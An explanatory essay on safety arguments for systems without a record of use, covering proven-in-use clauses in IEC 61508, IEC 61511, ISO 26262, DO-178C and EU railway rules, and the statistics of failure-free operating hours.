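# Safety arguments for new systems that have no record of use

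## What is a safety argument, and what does past use add to it?

A safety argument is a reasoned claim that a system is safe enough to use. Engineers make such arguments for aircraft, railway signals, reactors and chemical plants, usually before the system enters service and to someone who can reject it, such as a regulator, customer or board. Some of the evidence comes from analysis and testing. If the system has already been in service, some also comes from records of how it behaved, which are called prior-use evidence. A new system has no such records, so its makers have to rely on other evidence.

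A safety case is a safety argument written out in full with its evidence attached. Bishop and Bloomfield (1998), in *A Methodology for Safety Case Development*, define it as documented evidence that makes a sound and persuasive argument for calling a system "adequately safe for a given application in a given environment". The UK Ministry of Defence's definition, which ASEMS Online's *Safety Case and Safety Case Report* (2024) reproduces, is similar and also ties the case to an application and an environment. A safety case for flying a helicopter over the North Sea therefore does not cover flying the same helicopter in a desert.

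The word "adequately" matters too. The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), which writes many of the standards in this field, defines safety as freedom from unacceptable risk, and *Functional Safety* (Lundteigen, 2026) points out that somebody then has to decide what is acceptable. The burden of proof lies with the developer. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024), which calls for developers of the most capable AI models to write safety cases as well, assumes that a system is unsafe until a convincing argument shows otherwise. It also insists that the argument address the outcome as well as the process, so a developer who has followed a standard must still explain why following it makes the system safe enough.

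According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), the safety case entered British nuclear regulation in 1965 and later spread to offshore oil (after the Piper Alpha platform exploded in 1988), the railways and defence. US aircraft certification relies instead on system safety assessments, in which the manufacturer shows that failures with worse effects are less likely.

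### Claim, argument and evidence

Suppose a chemical reactor has a temperature sensor. If the reactor overheats, the sensor has to report it so that a controller can close the feed valve and shut the plant down. For simplicity, this example assumes that the controller and the valve always work.

The claim might be that the sensor will miss at most one in 200 overheatings. If the reactor overheats about once a year, that means at most one missed shutdown in about 200 years. The plant's owner has to decide whether that is rare enough.

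The evidence might be a count of failures. Suppose 2,000 sensors of the same model have run in other plants for five years, a total of 87.6 million hours, and 88 of them failed without anyone noticing until the next inspection. That is roughly one hidden failure per million hours.

The argument is the reasoning that leads from the count to the claim. If maintenance staff test the sensor once a year, or every 8,760 hours, a hidden failure lies undiscovered for half a year on average. The chance that the sensor is dead when the reactor overheats is then about

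10⁻⁶ × 8,760 ÷ 2 ≈ 0.0044,

or one in 230. So the claim holds, provided that the inspections caught every dead sensor, that the other plants reported what they found, and that those plants worked their sensors much as this one will. None of these provisos appears in the count. An assessor who checks only the arithmetic will miss all of them.

This is a probabilistic argument. Bishop and Bloomfield list two other types. A deterministic argument uses fixed rules to show whether a claim is true or false, such as a formal proof that the controller's program closes the valve at every reading above the limit. A qualitative argument relies on factors only indirectly linked to the property in question, such as skilled staff or a good quality-management system. The evidence can come from the design, the development process, reliability testing (which they call simulated experience) or experience in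 the field. They also suggest supporting an important claim with two independent arguments, so that the claim still has support if one of them is flawed.

Bishop and Bloomfield observe that the makers of an established design can support a reliability claim with its record in the field, while the makers of a new one can use reliability tests and their development process instead. But Bishop and Bloomfield's rules of thumb for keeping down cost and risk include avoiding novelty and using components with known performance, which suggests that they did not consider these alternatives an equal substitute for a field record.

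### Hazards, operating profiles and integrity levels

An argument that the hazards are under control needs a list of them. A hazard is a condition of the system that can lead to harm. In Lundteigen's example of a washing machine, the hazards are the turning drum and the water, and the hazardous event is the door opening while the machine runs. In the reactor, the hazard is a vessel of hot reactants.

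A system's operating profile is the range of inputs and conditions it meets in use and how often each occurs. For the sensor, this covers the temperatures it reads, how fast they change, how much the pipework vibrates, and what share of its life it spends in each condition. The same sensor can have very different profiles in two plants.

How reliable a protective function must be depends on the hazard it guards against and how much risk people will accept. IEC 61508, the general international standard for electronic and programmable safety systems, defines four grades of required reliability, called safety integrity levels (SILs). Each grade limits dangerous failures, using a measure that depends on how often the function has to act. The standard was first published in 1998 and is now in its second edition, from 2010. The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* gives early 2027 as the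 expected date for a third.

| Level | Chance of failing when needed (less than one demand a year) | Dangerous failures per hour (frequent or continuous demand) |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

The grade applies to a function, such as closing the feed valve when the reactor overheats, not to the whole plant. A target of one failure in 200 demands falls within SIL 2. At SIL 4, a function that works continuously must average less than one dangerous failure in 100 million hours, or more than 11,000 years for a single unit. Lundteigen notes that some industries exclude SIL 4 as unrealistic, though many railway signalling functions meet it.

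Lundteigen explains that the standard uses grades as well as probabilities because the probabilities leave out some types of failure. Each grade therefore also sets requirements for hardware architecture, software, procedures and tools, so a low computed failure rate is not enough to meet the standard. These requirements get stricter from SIL 1 to SIL 4.

### Why a clean record can hide a design fault

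The probabilities best capture random hardware failure, in which a part degrades and fails at a time nobody can predict. Lundteigen and Rausand explain in *Failures and Failure Classification* that ageing hardly matters during a component's useful life, and the failure rate is constant. The component later starts to wear out, and the rate changes with age. Past use is a good guide to the failure rate in both periods. No one can tell which sensor will fail next, but a large fleet gives a steady average, and the next thousand sensors of that model will probably fail at about the same rate as the last thousand.

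Unlike a random failure, a systematic failure comes from a fault in design, specification or software, and it recurs whenever the triggering conditions do. *Systematic failure* (2014), an entry in Electropedia, the IEC's online vocabulary, describes a failure "related in a deterministic way to a certain cause", which only a change to the design, the manufacturing process, the procedures or something similar can remove. IADC Lexicon's *Random Failure* reproduces a passage from an ISO technical report, according to which a systematic failure occurs with probability 1 when some conditions are met.

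Now suppose that the sensor's software contains a filter. Electrical noise sometimes makes the reading jump, so the programmers set the filter to discard any reading that rises too fast to be real. This has never caused a problem in the 2,000 sensors already in service, because the plants that use them heat up slowly. In the new reactor, the reaction can run away, and the temperature then rises faster than the programmers thought possible. The sensor discards the true readings and keeps reporting the last normal one.

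The 87.6 million hours contain no information about this fault, because the condition that triggers it never arose. Evidence about the fault depends on how often that condition arises, which a log of hours and failures does not record. More sensors in the same slow plants would add hours but no evidence about this fault. A backup sensor of the same model would discard the same readings at the same moment. Once the programmers correct the filter, the record strictly describes an earlier version of the software.

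According to a note in IEC 61508, reproduced in the mailing-list thread *Systematic and random error in systems*, engineers can predict rates of random hardware failure "with reasonable accuracy", but systematic failures "by their very nature" do not allow this, because the events that lead to them are hard to predict. However, if triggering conditions occur by chance, and about as often next year as last year, systematic failures will look random from the outside, and a long record does put a limit on how frequent they are. That seems right, but it only works while the operating profile stays the same. A new plant, route or kind of user can change the profile overnight, even if the system itself stays the same.

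When software-based programmable controllers began to compete with electromechanical relays in safety systems in the 1980s, many safety professionals doubted that the controllers were fit for the job. They were familiar with relays, whose behaviour was fairly easy to check, and they worried that software faults could stay hidden for long periods until particular operating conditions triggered them.

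### What use finds that analysis misses

Past use still has value because analysis can miss hazards. Analysis starts from a list of hazards, which people commonly draw up in a workshop with the help of checklists. Testers then test against a specification based on that list. If nobody in the workshop thought of a fast temperature rise, nobody writes a requirement about it or tests for it. Every step of the argument can then be correct even though the sensor is unfit for the reactor.

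Real operation exposes a system to conditions nobody thought to test, such as odd combinations of weather and load, operators who take shortcuts, lapses in maintenance and interference from neighbouring equipment. It therefore checks the specification and the hazard list as well as the product. It can also reveal precursors, the smaller events that show a hazard is real before it kills anyone. Safety cases rely on evidence from operation more than their readers may realise. Bishop and Bloomfield remark that when a system goes into service, its safety case will quite often contain plausible but unverified assumptions about components. They propose accepting the system conditionally, monitoring the doubtful points in operation and gathering field evidence on them.

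Past use helps a safety argument only if someone examines what it reveals, and a record without accidents gives people little reason to look. According to the official review of the loss of a British Nimrod aircraft, as relayed in Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities*, an analysis of past incidents alone could have rated the space shuttle Challenger safe the day before it broke up in 1986, or Piper Alpha safe the day before it exploded. A precursor to an accident is strong evidence that a hazard exists, but the absence of precursors is much weaker evidence that there is no hazard. How much weaker depends on the length of the record and how well its operating profile matches the one to come.

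### Own record, predecessor's record, no relevant record

It matters a great deal whose record a safety argument uses. Some systems have their own record, some rely on a predecessor's, and some have no relevant record.

The Royal Air Force's Nimrod patrol aircraft had been flying for decades when one caught fire in the air over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people aboard. Haddon-Cave (2017) recalls in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* that the fleet had a long history of fuel leaks. Those responsible for the safety case failed to make proper use of this evidence.

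Boeing's 737 MAX crashed twice within five months in 2018 and 2019. The argument for its safety relied on the enormous record of earlier 737s in airline service. Much of that record applied to the new aircraft, but it did not cover everything Boeing had changed. So neither the Nimrod nor the 737 MAX is a pure case of missing evidence.

It can be hard to separate a system's own record from a predecessor's, because systems in long service rarely stay unchanged. Slides from a lecture at HAW Hamburg (2025) show the problem for the Chinook, a transport helicopter that has flown since 1961. An assessor can start from a proven design, competent operators, and a history of faults, reliability and accidents, including several losses. But the helicopter also has new systems, replacements for obsolete parts, modifications that only the UK has made, and greater complexity. Standards have also changed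 over time and differ between the United States and Britain. The assessor therefore has to work out how much of the record still applies to each of the helicopter's systems.

Other systems fall between having a predecessor's record and having no record at all. Lithium-ion batteries had been used for years when Boeing chose them for its 787 airliner, but very little of that use was in large airliners. Frontier AI models (general-purpose models at or near the highest capability of their time) may also belong here, because each has predecessors with many users but may be able to do things they could not.

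Titan, the submersible that imploded on its way to the wreck of the Titanic in 2023, is the closest example to a system with no relevant record. Its passenger hull was largely carbon fibre, a material with almost no history in crewed vessels at that depth. Even Titan had made some earlier dives, so its operator had a very short record to point to.

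## What do the standards require before past use counts as evidence?

Several safety standards accept a record of past use in place of some of the evidence about a product's development, but none of them treats years without an accident as enough. This route is called "proven in use" in IEC 61508, "prior use" in the process industries, and "service history" in aviation.

Andy Loebl of Oak Ridge National Laboratory studied a claim of this type for the US nuclear regulator between 2008 and 2010. In *Proposed rewrite of IEC 61508 "proven in use" assessment conditions for SW*, Loebl (2013) recalls that a company and its partner wanted to put their software into new power reactors on the ground that it had run for four or five decades without a failure. Before accepting this, an assessor would need to know whether the earlier users ran the same software throughout, whether they used it the way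 it would be used in a new reactor, whether anyone would have noticed and recorded a failure, and whether those decades were long enough, given how reliable a reactor's software has to be.

These questions correspond to four conditions: a stable design, the same operating profile, complete failure reporting and enough exposure. The standards differ in how strictly they set each condition, most of all the operating profile.

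### The proven-in-use route in IEC 61508

IEC 61508 lets manufacturers choose how to deal with systematic faults. *The Math Behind Proven in Use*, a blog post by the chip maker Analog Devices, describes the two main routes. Under route 1S, the manufacturer develops the component according to the standard. Route 2S, the proven-in-use route, is for a component that was developed another way but has a long operating history. The conditions for this route are in clause 7.4.10 of part 2. Software has a further route, which relies on analysis and testing of the existing code and needs no history.

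The IEC has explained the conditions in an answer to a frequent question, which Omron, a maker of automation equipment, reproduces in its online knowledge base. The answer dates from the first edition, where the clause had a different number, but the approach is the same:

- The earlier conditions of use must be the same as the new ones, or "sufficiently close" to them.
- If they differ in any way, the claimant must show by analysis and testing that undiscovered systematic faults are unlikely enough for the required SIL.
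- The claimed failure rate needs a sufficient statistical basis, and the collection of failure data must be adequate.
- The assessment must take into account the component's complexity, its share of the risk reduction, the consequences if it fails, and the novelty of its design.
- The new system may use only those functions and interfaces of the component that meet the requirements.

In the 2010 edition, the claim applies only to a specific configuration of the component. A manufacturer who later modifies the component must follow the standard's ordinary modification procedure, which includes an impact analysis.

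The temperature sensor described earlier discards any reading that rises too fast, and its record comes from plants that heat up slowly. If the owner of the new reactor notices that it can heat up faster, the owner has to analyse and test that difference in the conditions of use. A single test with a fast rise would expose the fault. But if nobody thinks of heating rate as a condition of use, the two uses look the same and the sensor passes. Analog Devices points out in a blog post that the standard requires an impact analysis of any difference but gives no guidance on what might have an impact. The post's own suggestions include the temperature range, a faster clock, a different power supply and a different spread of input values.

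A successful claim based on past use covers only systematic faults. According to the answer that Omron reproduces, the manufacturer must still calculate the rate of dangerous random failures, meet the standard's limits on hardware architecture, and show that the system behaves properly when it detects a fault.

Field records can also help with the architecture limits, through route 2H. These limits set the minimum number of hardware faults that the function must survive. Under route 1H, this minimum depends partly on the share of a device's failures that are harmless or caught by self-tests. Route 2H replaces that calculation with failure data from similar devices in similar service, at a higher level of confidence. The process-industry standard IEC 61511 has rules derived from route 2H, under which a SIL 1 function need not survive any fault, a SIL 3 function must survive one, and a SIL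 4 function must survive two.

### How close is "sufficiently close"?

Part 3 of IEC 61508, which covers software, sets a comparable test by requiring the earlier use to be "sufficiently similar". Peter Bernard Ladkin of the University of Bielefeld, who worked on the German committee for that part, thought this was too lax. In *Assessing Critical SW as "Proven in Use"* (2013), he invents a case to show why.

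A supplier has sold a robust temperature sensor for years, and version 1.4 of its software has run for half a million hours in 100 sensors without a dangerous failure. The supplier then has to replace some discontinued auxiliary chips, and has excellent evidence that the new ones respond to every instruction exactly as the old ones did. In the plants that produced the record, the air around the sensor is normally at about 100°C. When a fault occasionally raises it to 500°C, the operators shut the plant down, which restarts the software. The new customer's plant reaches such temperatures for a few hours every day and keeps running. An assessor judges the two uses sufficiently similar because both are within the sensor's specification.

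The replacement chips tolerate these conditions less well. Sometimes they send four error signals at once, which the software has never had to handle. It has room to log only two such bursts, so on the third the memory overflows and the software stops. In the old plants, a restart would have cleared the memory before that happened. The sensor in the new plant fails dangerously about once every two weeks, although its SIL 1 rating allows only about one such failure in ten years.

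This sensor had a new component, for which the evidence was good, and a new operating profile. The fault appeared only when the two changes were combined. The part of the software that failed also kept the log, so the log might have missed the failure. Ladkin concludes that statisticians would accept the record only if the software received the same distribution of inputs in both uses, failure detection was perfect, and the history was long enough. Correcting the fault would not restore the claim, because version 1.5 would be new software in a new environment and version 1.4 had been "disproven in use".

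An invented case cannot show how often assessors make this mistake. But in the mailing-list discussion *Qualifying SW as "proven in use"*, Ladkin (2013) also reports that many people on the IEC's own maintenance teams for the standard found the criteria unsatisfactory in some way. In the same discussion, Bishop (2013) called it "pretty tricky" to show that two environments are the same, and added that if they differ, it is not clear that a record supports any claim. This is stricter than IEC 61508, which lets analysis and testing make up for a difference.

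The German committee finished a proposed replacement in July 2013. In the announcement, which Loebl quotes, Ladkin explained that the committee had tried to spell out the conditions under which future use has statistical properties identical to those of the recorded use, including the condition that the records are truthful. The proposal was meant to become a technical specification, which the IEC can publish when a subject is not ready for a full standard.

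The IEC (2016) published such a document, IEC TS 61508-3-1, for existing software in SIL 1 and SIL 2 functions. The claimant must document every combination of inputs, sequence of operations and timing that the new use will involve. Those combinations must have occurred in the earlier use "with the same relative frequency". The hardware and the pattern of demands must be identical, and there must be adequate evidence that the records are complete. The claimant must also test the software on the hardware that will run it and estimate how much confidence the tests give.

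Suppose that fast temperature rises made up one in a million readings in the old plants and make up one in a hundred in the new reactor. Under this wording the claim fails, even though the software has processed both kinds of reading before. Ladkin's supplier would fail too. But few products may be able to pass. The IEC notes that proof could be difficult where the inputs are analogue, as temperatures are. It also notes that hidden internal states can make software respond differently even when its inputs are the same.

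The IEC intended the specification to replace the route 2S text for software in a later revision of the standard. The second edition is still in force. Voting on parts 2 and 7 of the third edition closed on 13 November 2026, and both parts were still in development in mid-November. The IEC does not mention the proven-in-use clause in its list of main changes to part 2. For part 7, it lists new wording, explanations and examples in Annex D, the guidance on proven in use. Ladkin and Littlewood (2015), in *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software*, had complained that the existing annex was sparse and sometimes misleading.

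### Prior use in process plants

Chemical plants, refineries and similar sites follow IEC 61511. The document set the IEC (2026) issued in February still contains the 2016 edition of part 1, with a 2017 amendment. The standard is written for the people who design and run safety systems at these sites. They often know a device from long experience even though nobody has assessed it against IEC 61508.

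The IEC (2016) requires four kinds of evidence before a plant selects a device based on prior use. The plant has to consider the manufacturer's quality and configuration management, identify and specify the device, demonstrate how it performed in similar operating environments, and state the volume of operating experience. Experience outside safety systems can count for sensors and valves, because they usually behave the same way whether or not they are part of a safety system. A plant can keep its records as a list of approved devices. Engineers add a device once there is enough experience of it and remove it if it performs badly.

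Every device must have a revision number. If the manufacturer changes the device, its earlier record of use can still count as evidence, but the plant must evaluate how significant the change is and justify continuing to rely on that record.

"Similar" is a looser test than the one in the technical specification, and how much that matters depends on the device. A valve has relatively few ways to fail, and engineers know most of the conditions that affect it. Even so, the IEC notes that a valve that moves often can have a different failure rate from one that stands still for long periods. Software makes similarity much harder to judge, and the clauses get stricter as devices become more programmable:

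- For devices with a fixed program and adjustable settings, such as many modern sensors, prior use can support functions up to SIL 3. The plant must check every setting that could affect safety and show that unused features are unlikely to interfere. SIL 3 also requires an assessment of the device.
- For controllers that engineers program in a restricted language, the limit is SIL 2. The plant must identify every difference between the old and new environments and assess it by analysis and testing, as appropriate. A SIL 2 controller needs a formal assessment as well, which must show, among other things, that it "does not use artificial intelligence or dynamic reconfiguration".
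- For devices that engineers program in an unrestricted language, prior use is not an option. They must comply with IEC 61508.

These restrictions make sense, because a more flexible device can do more things that its earlier users never asked of it.

IEC 61511 does not specify how many hours of use a prior-use claim requires. In a note, the IEC remarks that credible failure statistics typically need much more experience than a prior-use claim does. A plant could therefore have enough evidence to select a sensor but too little to calculate its failure rate, which it would have to take from other data.

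Keeping good records is the main practical obstacle. The 61508 Association's *Proven-in-Use Policy* (2021), which covers both standards, calls the requirements "very demanding". At a minimum, the user needs a formal system that separates safe failures from dangerous ones, recorded hours of use, a history of firmware revisions, evidence that the applications are clearly comparable, and proof that someone reviews the data regularly. The user may hand the assessment to a supplier but remains responsible for it. Process Online's *Proven in prior use* adds that IEC 61508 requires the claimant to show that all dangerous failures were detected and recorded. This means that a plant's periodic tests must be close to 100% effective, as the sensor calculation in the previous section assumed.

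### Cars and airborne software

ISO 26262, the standard for road vehicles (second edition, 2018), covers the proven-in-use argument in part 8, clause 14. The clause applies to a product whose definition and conditions of use are identical or very similar to those of a product already on the road. The manufacturer must describe the product and its earlier use, keep it under change control, and analyse any changes to the product or its conditions of use since the record began.

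The manufacturer then counts reported failures that the product caused and that could have led to a breach of a safety goal. For a given target rate, the clause requires fewer hours than IEC 61508 because it needs only 70% confidence, rather than 95% or 99%. Analog Devices notes that IEC 61508 uses the statistics to argue that systematic faults are under control, whereas ISO 26262 uses them to show that random and systematic failures together are rare enough.

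The count depends on accurate reporting, and Analog Devices lists several ways reporting goes wrong. Software failures can disappear quickly and be hard to reproduce, and users are accustomed to tolerating glitches. A backup can hide the failure of the part it replaces. People may not report failures with minor consequences, and some products counted as in service are really spares in a warehouse. All of these make a product look more reliable than it is. Some engineers argue that any systematic failure should be corrected and the count restarted, but it can be hard to tell from a field report whether a failure was systematic.

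DO-178C, the airborne software standard that the US body RTCA published in 2011, treats product service history as an alternative method, which a developer can propose in place of some of the usual evidence. The developer has to set out the case in the certification plan and get the aviation authority to accept it. The developer must have kept the software under configuration control throughout the service period. Users must have reported problems reliably, and the reports must still be available. The developer must also analyse how every change to the software affects the record, and uncontrolled changes to the running code can invalidate the whole history. If the old and new environments differ, the developer has to do additional verification.

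The amount of past use that DO-178C requires depends on the software's role in the safety of the aircraft, how relevant the earlier use was, and which of the standard's objectives the history is meant to satisfy. The standard sets no fixed number of hours, so the authority has more discretion than an assessor has under ISO 26262, where a formula determines the required hours.

### Comparison with a reference system on the railways

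The clauses above mostly concern a component's own record, but European railway law also lets the record of one system support the acceptance of another. The rule is in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) No 402/2013* (2013), which applies to anyone who changes a railway system, for example by introducing new trains, signals or procedures. This person or company, the "proposer", first decides whether the change is significant for safety. The criteria include how bad a failure could be, how complex the change is, whether it can be monitored and reversed, and how new it is to both the organisation and the sector. The proposer must also consider together any recent safety-related changes that each seemed insignificant, which makes it harder for a system to drift from its original design unnoticed.

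If the change is significant, the proposer must show that the risk from each hazard is acceptable. The regulation gives three principles for this, which the proposer can combine. The independent assessor may not dictate which to use.

The proposer applies codes of practice, which are written rules that the railway sector widely recognises and that are relevant to the hazard. The risk then counts as acceptable without further analysis.

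**Comparison with a reference system.** The proposer shows that a similar system already covers the hazard. The reference system must have "already been proven in-use to have an acceptable safety level", and it must still qualify for approval in the country that will introduce the change. An old design that would no longer gain approval cannot serve, however good its record. The reference system must also meet three similarity conditions:

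- It has similar functions and interfaces.
- Its users operate it under similar operational conditions.
- They use it under similar environmental conditions.

In **explicit risk estimation**, the proposer estimates the risk directly, in numbers or in words, and compares it with a criterion for acceptable risk. This principle applies to hazards that the other two principles do not cover. According to the European Commission, proposers often use it for complex or innovative changes. The estimate must be robust enough that a minor change in the assumptions does not significantly change the safety requirements.

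Suppose a railway buys trains whose doors closely resemble doors already in service. It can accept the known hazards of the new doors by comparison with the older ones, and take its safety requirements from the older doors' safety analyses or records. If the new doors have a different obstacle detector, that is a deviation, and the railway has to show that they are still at least as safe as the older doors. It can do this by comparing them with another reference system or by using one of the other two principles. If it cannot show this, it must add safety measures.

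When a railway proposer relies on a reference system, hazard identification may be limited to checking that the reference system is relevant and listing how the new one differs from it. The weak point is that the proposer may miss a difference. That difference then gets no analysis, and the hazards it creates may get none either, because nobody has examined the new system from scratch.

The regulation is stricter about a closely related decision. When one assessor has approved a system, a later assessor must accept the first assessor's report only if the system will be used under "the same" functional, operational and environmental conditions. For a reference system, "similar" conditions are enough. That may be reasonable, since the proposer still has to justify the deviations, but the argument then depends on the proposer's judgement of what counts as a deviation. The EU's code of practice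 for general-purpose AI models includes a comparable rule based on similarity to an earlier model.

### The clauses compared

| Clause | Stable design | Same operating profile | Complete failure reporting | Enough exposure | Left to judgement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IEC 61508-2, clause 7.4.10 (route 2S) | Specific configuration; impact analysis of changes | Same or "sufficiently close"; impact analysis of differences | Adequate data collection | Sufficient statistical basis for the SIL | How close the two uses must be |
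| IEC TS 61508-3-1 (software, SIL 1 and 2) | Documented software on identical hardware | Same inputs, sequences and timing, equally often | Evidence that records are complete | Every claimed combination must have occurred | Whether the evidence of completeness is adequate |
| IEC 61511-1, clause 11.5 (prior use) | Revision number; evaluation of each change | "Similar" operating environments | Documented performance | No fixed number of hours | How similar the environments must be, and how much experience is enough |
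| ISO 26262-8, clause 14 | Change control; analysis of changes | Identical, or with a great deal in common | Count of reported failures | Hours from a formula, at 70% confidence | How much the two uses must have in common |
| DO-178C, product service history | Configuration control; analysis of changes | Relevant environment; extra verification if it differs | Reliable and retrievable problem reports | No fixed number of hours | How relevant the history is, and how much is enough |
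| Regulation 402/2013, reference system | Justification of every deviation | Similar functions, interfaces, operation and environment | No separate condition | No fixed number of hours | What counts as similar, and as "proven in-use" |

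## How much failure-free use does a claim need, and does a predecessor's record count?

A record without failures makes high failure rates implausible, and a longer record rules out lower rates, but no record can show that the rate is zero. The hours of use that IEC 61508 and ISO 26262 require come from a short calculation, which also shows why a new system cannot meet the strictest targets with a failure-free record.

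### The rule for a clean record

If a component fails dangerously at a constant rate of r failures per hour, the chance that it runs for t hours without failing is e⁻ʳᵗ. At one failure per million hours, it has a 37% chance of surviving a million hours and a 5% chance of surviving three million. If it does survive three million, either its true rate is below one per million hours or it was lucky, with at most a 5% chance of lasting that long.

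An assessor who wants to claim, with confidence C, that the rate is below r therefore needs a long enough record. A component with rate r must have had at most a 1 − C chance of producing it. Setting e⁻ʳᵗ equal to 1 − C and solving for t gives

t = −ln(1 − C) ÷ r.

The fraction's numerator is 1.2 for 70% confidence, 3.0 for 95% and 4.6 for 99%. A claim of less than one failure in ten million hours (10⁻⁷ per hour, the boundary between SIL 2 and SIL 3) therefore needs 12 million, 30 million or 46 million hours of failure-free use, respectively.

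For a failure rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour at 95% confidence, the formula gives three billion hours of failure-free use, or about 340,000 years for a single unit. A thousand units running day and night would need about 340 years. Aviation authorities apply this target to catastrophic failures in airliners, and it is less extreme than it looks. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) point out in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that a system that just meets it still has about a 10% chance of failing catastrophically at least once in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years. Each aircraft also has many such systems.

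Confidence in this sense is a property of the test. A component with a failure rate of r or worse would fail a test at 95% confidence at least 95% of the time. This differs from the probability that a particular component is good enough, which also depends on what the assessor had reason to believe beforehand.

The same rule works for functions that act only on demand, with demands counted instead of hours. The reactor's temperature sensor had a target of at most one missed overheating in 200, and showing this at 95% confidence would take about 600 overheatings without a miss. Reactors do not overheat that often, so testers would have to simulate most of the 600.

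An annex to IEC 61508 gives both versions of the calculation (IEC, 2000). At 95% confidence, the failure-free use required runs from 300 demands or three million hours for SIL 1 to 300,000 demands or three billion hours for SIL 4. Each figure is set by the lowest failure rate or probability in the SIL band. For example, three million hours demonstrate a rate below 10⁻⁶ per hour, although a SIL 1 function may fail at up to 10⁻⁵ per hour. Analog Devices suggests this may be because a component is only one part of a safety function and should use up only about a tenth of the failures allowed.

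### When the record contains failures

A failure makes the claim more expensive but does not rule it out. If the record contains f failures, the hours needed are

t = χ²(C, 2f + 2) ÷ 2r.

Here χ² stands for a value from the chi-squared distribution, which statisticians have tabulated. A quantity that follows this distribution, with 2f + 2 degrees of freedom, stays below that value with probability C. With no failures and 95% confidence the value is 5.99, and half of that is the 3.0 of the simpler rule. For a claim of 10⁻⁷ per hour, the formula gives these figures, in millions of hours:

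| Failures in the record | 70% confidence | 95% confidence | 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 | 30 | 46 |
| 1 | 24 | 47 | 66 |
| 2 | 36 | 63 | 84 |

This holds only if the manufacturer leaves the product as it was, because a corrected version starts a new record.

The kind of failure in the record also matters. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, consider a monitor that decides whether to overrule a self-driving car. The monitor can brake unnecessarily or miss a real danger, but a coarse log may record only that it was wrong. They find that assessors who try to compensate for the missing detail with cautious assumptions can still reach dangerously optimistic conclusions.

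### What the formula takes for granted

The formula assumes that someone detected every failure. If users notice only half of them, a clean record limits only the rate of noticed failures, and the claim needs twice as many hours. In practice, nobody knows what fraction users notice.

It also assumes that the future operating profile will be the same as the past one, and Ladkin and Littlewood insist that the two must be identical. For example, some software has a maintenance mode in which it stops doing its normal job, and a particular combination of inputs switches that mode on. A supplier's record of normal operation will not include this mode. If the new plant occasionally produces that combination, the software will fail each time, even though the two profiles match in every other respect.

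A system's reliability may depend on a condition that nobody knows about. Ladkin and Littlewood describe a developer who assured assessors that a program did not depend on satellite navigation signals. The assessors switched on a GPS jammer, and the program soon stopped working properly.

Finally, the failure rate has to be constant, which means the chance of failing in the next hour must not depend on what happened in earlier ones. Software often violates this because it has memory. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* (Daniels and Tudor, 2022) gives the example of a counter that works 65,535 times and then wraps round to zero, so that the program fails on the next run. Another example is a program that mishandles 29 February. If started on 1 March 2016, it would have run for 35,040 hours before failing on 29 February 2020. A thousand copies would have accumulated 35 million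 failure-free hours over the same period, enough to claim a failure rate below 10⁻⁷ per hour at 95% confidence, and all of them would then have failed on the same day.

Daniels and Tudor conclude that engineers should not treat software failures like random hardware failures. Ladkin and Littlewood would instead restrict the method to software that returns to a known starting state after each use, as some reactor protection systems do, because earlier runs then cannot affect later ones. This restriction excludes the counter example. The leap-day program violates the condition about profiles, since its record contained no 29 February. So these examples do not refute the formula, but they show how easily an assessor can wrongly believe that its conditions hold. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, note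 that even a slight dependence between successive outcomes can change the results significantly.

### Ladkin's sensor, in numbers

One false assumption can make a long record of use misleading. In an example Ladkin invented, a sensor's software had run for just over half a million hours without a dangerous failure, but it failed about once every two weeks in a new, hotter plant.

SIL 1 requires 230,000 failure-free hours for 90% confidence, 300,000 for 95% and 460,000 for 99%. Ladkin mislabels the last two figures as 90% and 95%, but the tables that Ladkin later published with Littlewood correctly match the multipliers 3 and 4.6 to 95% and 99%. The sensor's record was therefore stronger than Ladkin supposed, giving more than 99% confidence that the failure rate was below 10⁻⁵ per hour. In the new plant, the rate was about 300 times that limit.

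Ladkin also works from the upper end of the SIL 1 band. The IEC's annex takes the lower end, which would have required three million hours from the supplier at 95% confidence, so half a million would not have been enough. But a stricter threshold would only have delayed the mistake. If the supplier had collected six times as many hours in the old plants, the record would have passed, and the sensor would still have failed just as often in the new plant.

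Later in the story, the supplier corrects the software and sells 100 sensors with version 1.5 to plants like the new one, where they run for a total of half a million hours without failure. A customer then asks for SIL 2, which on Ladkin's reading takes three million such hours at 95% confidence. The supplier has to ask the customer to come back in two or three years, but the customer goes to a competitor. The competitor has less extensive records but has followed the development methods that IEC 61508 recommends for SIL 2, and the standard accepts this. Ladkin asks whether either company did anything wrong but does not answer.

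The question is awkward because the competitor's sensor has the same numerical target, and nobody has shown that the sensor meets it. Littlewood and Strigini examine, among other things, whether good development practice can substitute for the missing hours of failure-free use.

### Why other evidence does not close the gap

Littlewood and Strigini examined how far the main kinds of evidence that a developer might offer before a system enters service could go towards supporting target failure rates such as 10⁻⁹ per hour. Two NASA researchers, Butler and Finelli, made much the same case that year in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*.

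An observer who starts with no opinion about a program, and then watches it run for 1,000 hours without failing, should give even odds that it will last another 1,000. To expect a billion hours without failure, the observer has to see a billion first. An observer who expects a million hours after a test of only 1,000 must have more or less believed in the million before the test. Testing many copies at once helps, but not enough. Butler and Finelli calculate that if a system has a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight, a test of 10,000 copies would take 114 years on average to produce the first failure.

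They allow an exception for slow systems. If a system receives only one input a day and a computer can run each test in a tenth of a second, the expected test time falls to 1.3 years. The exception doesn't apply to a flight-control computer, which handles ten or more inputs a second.

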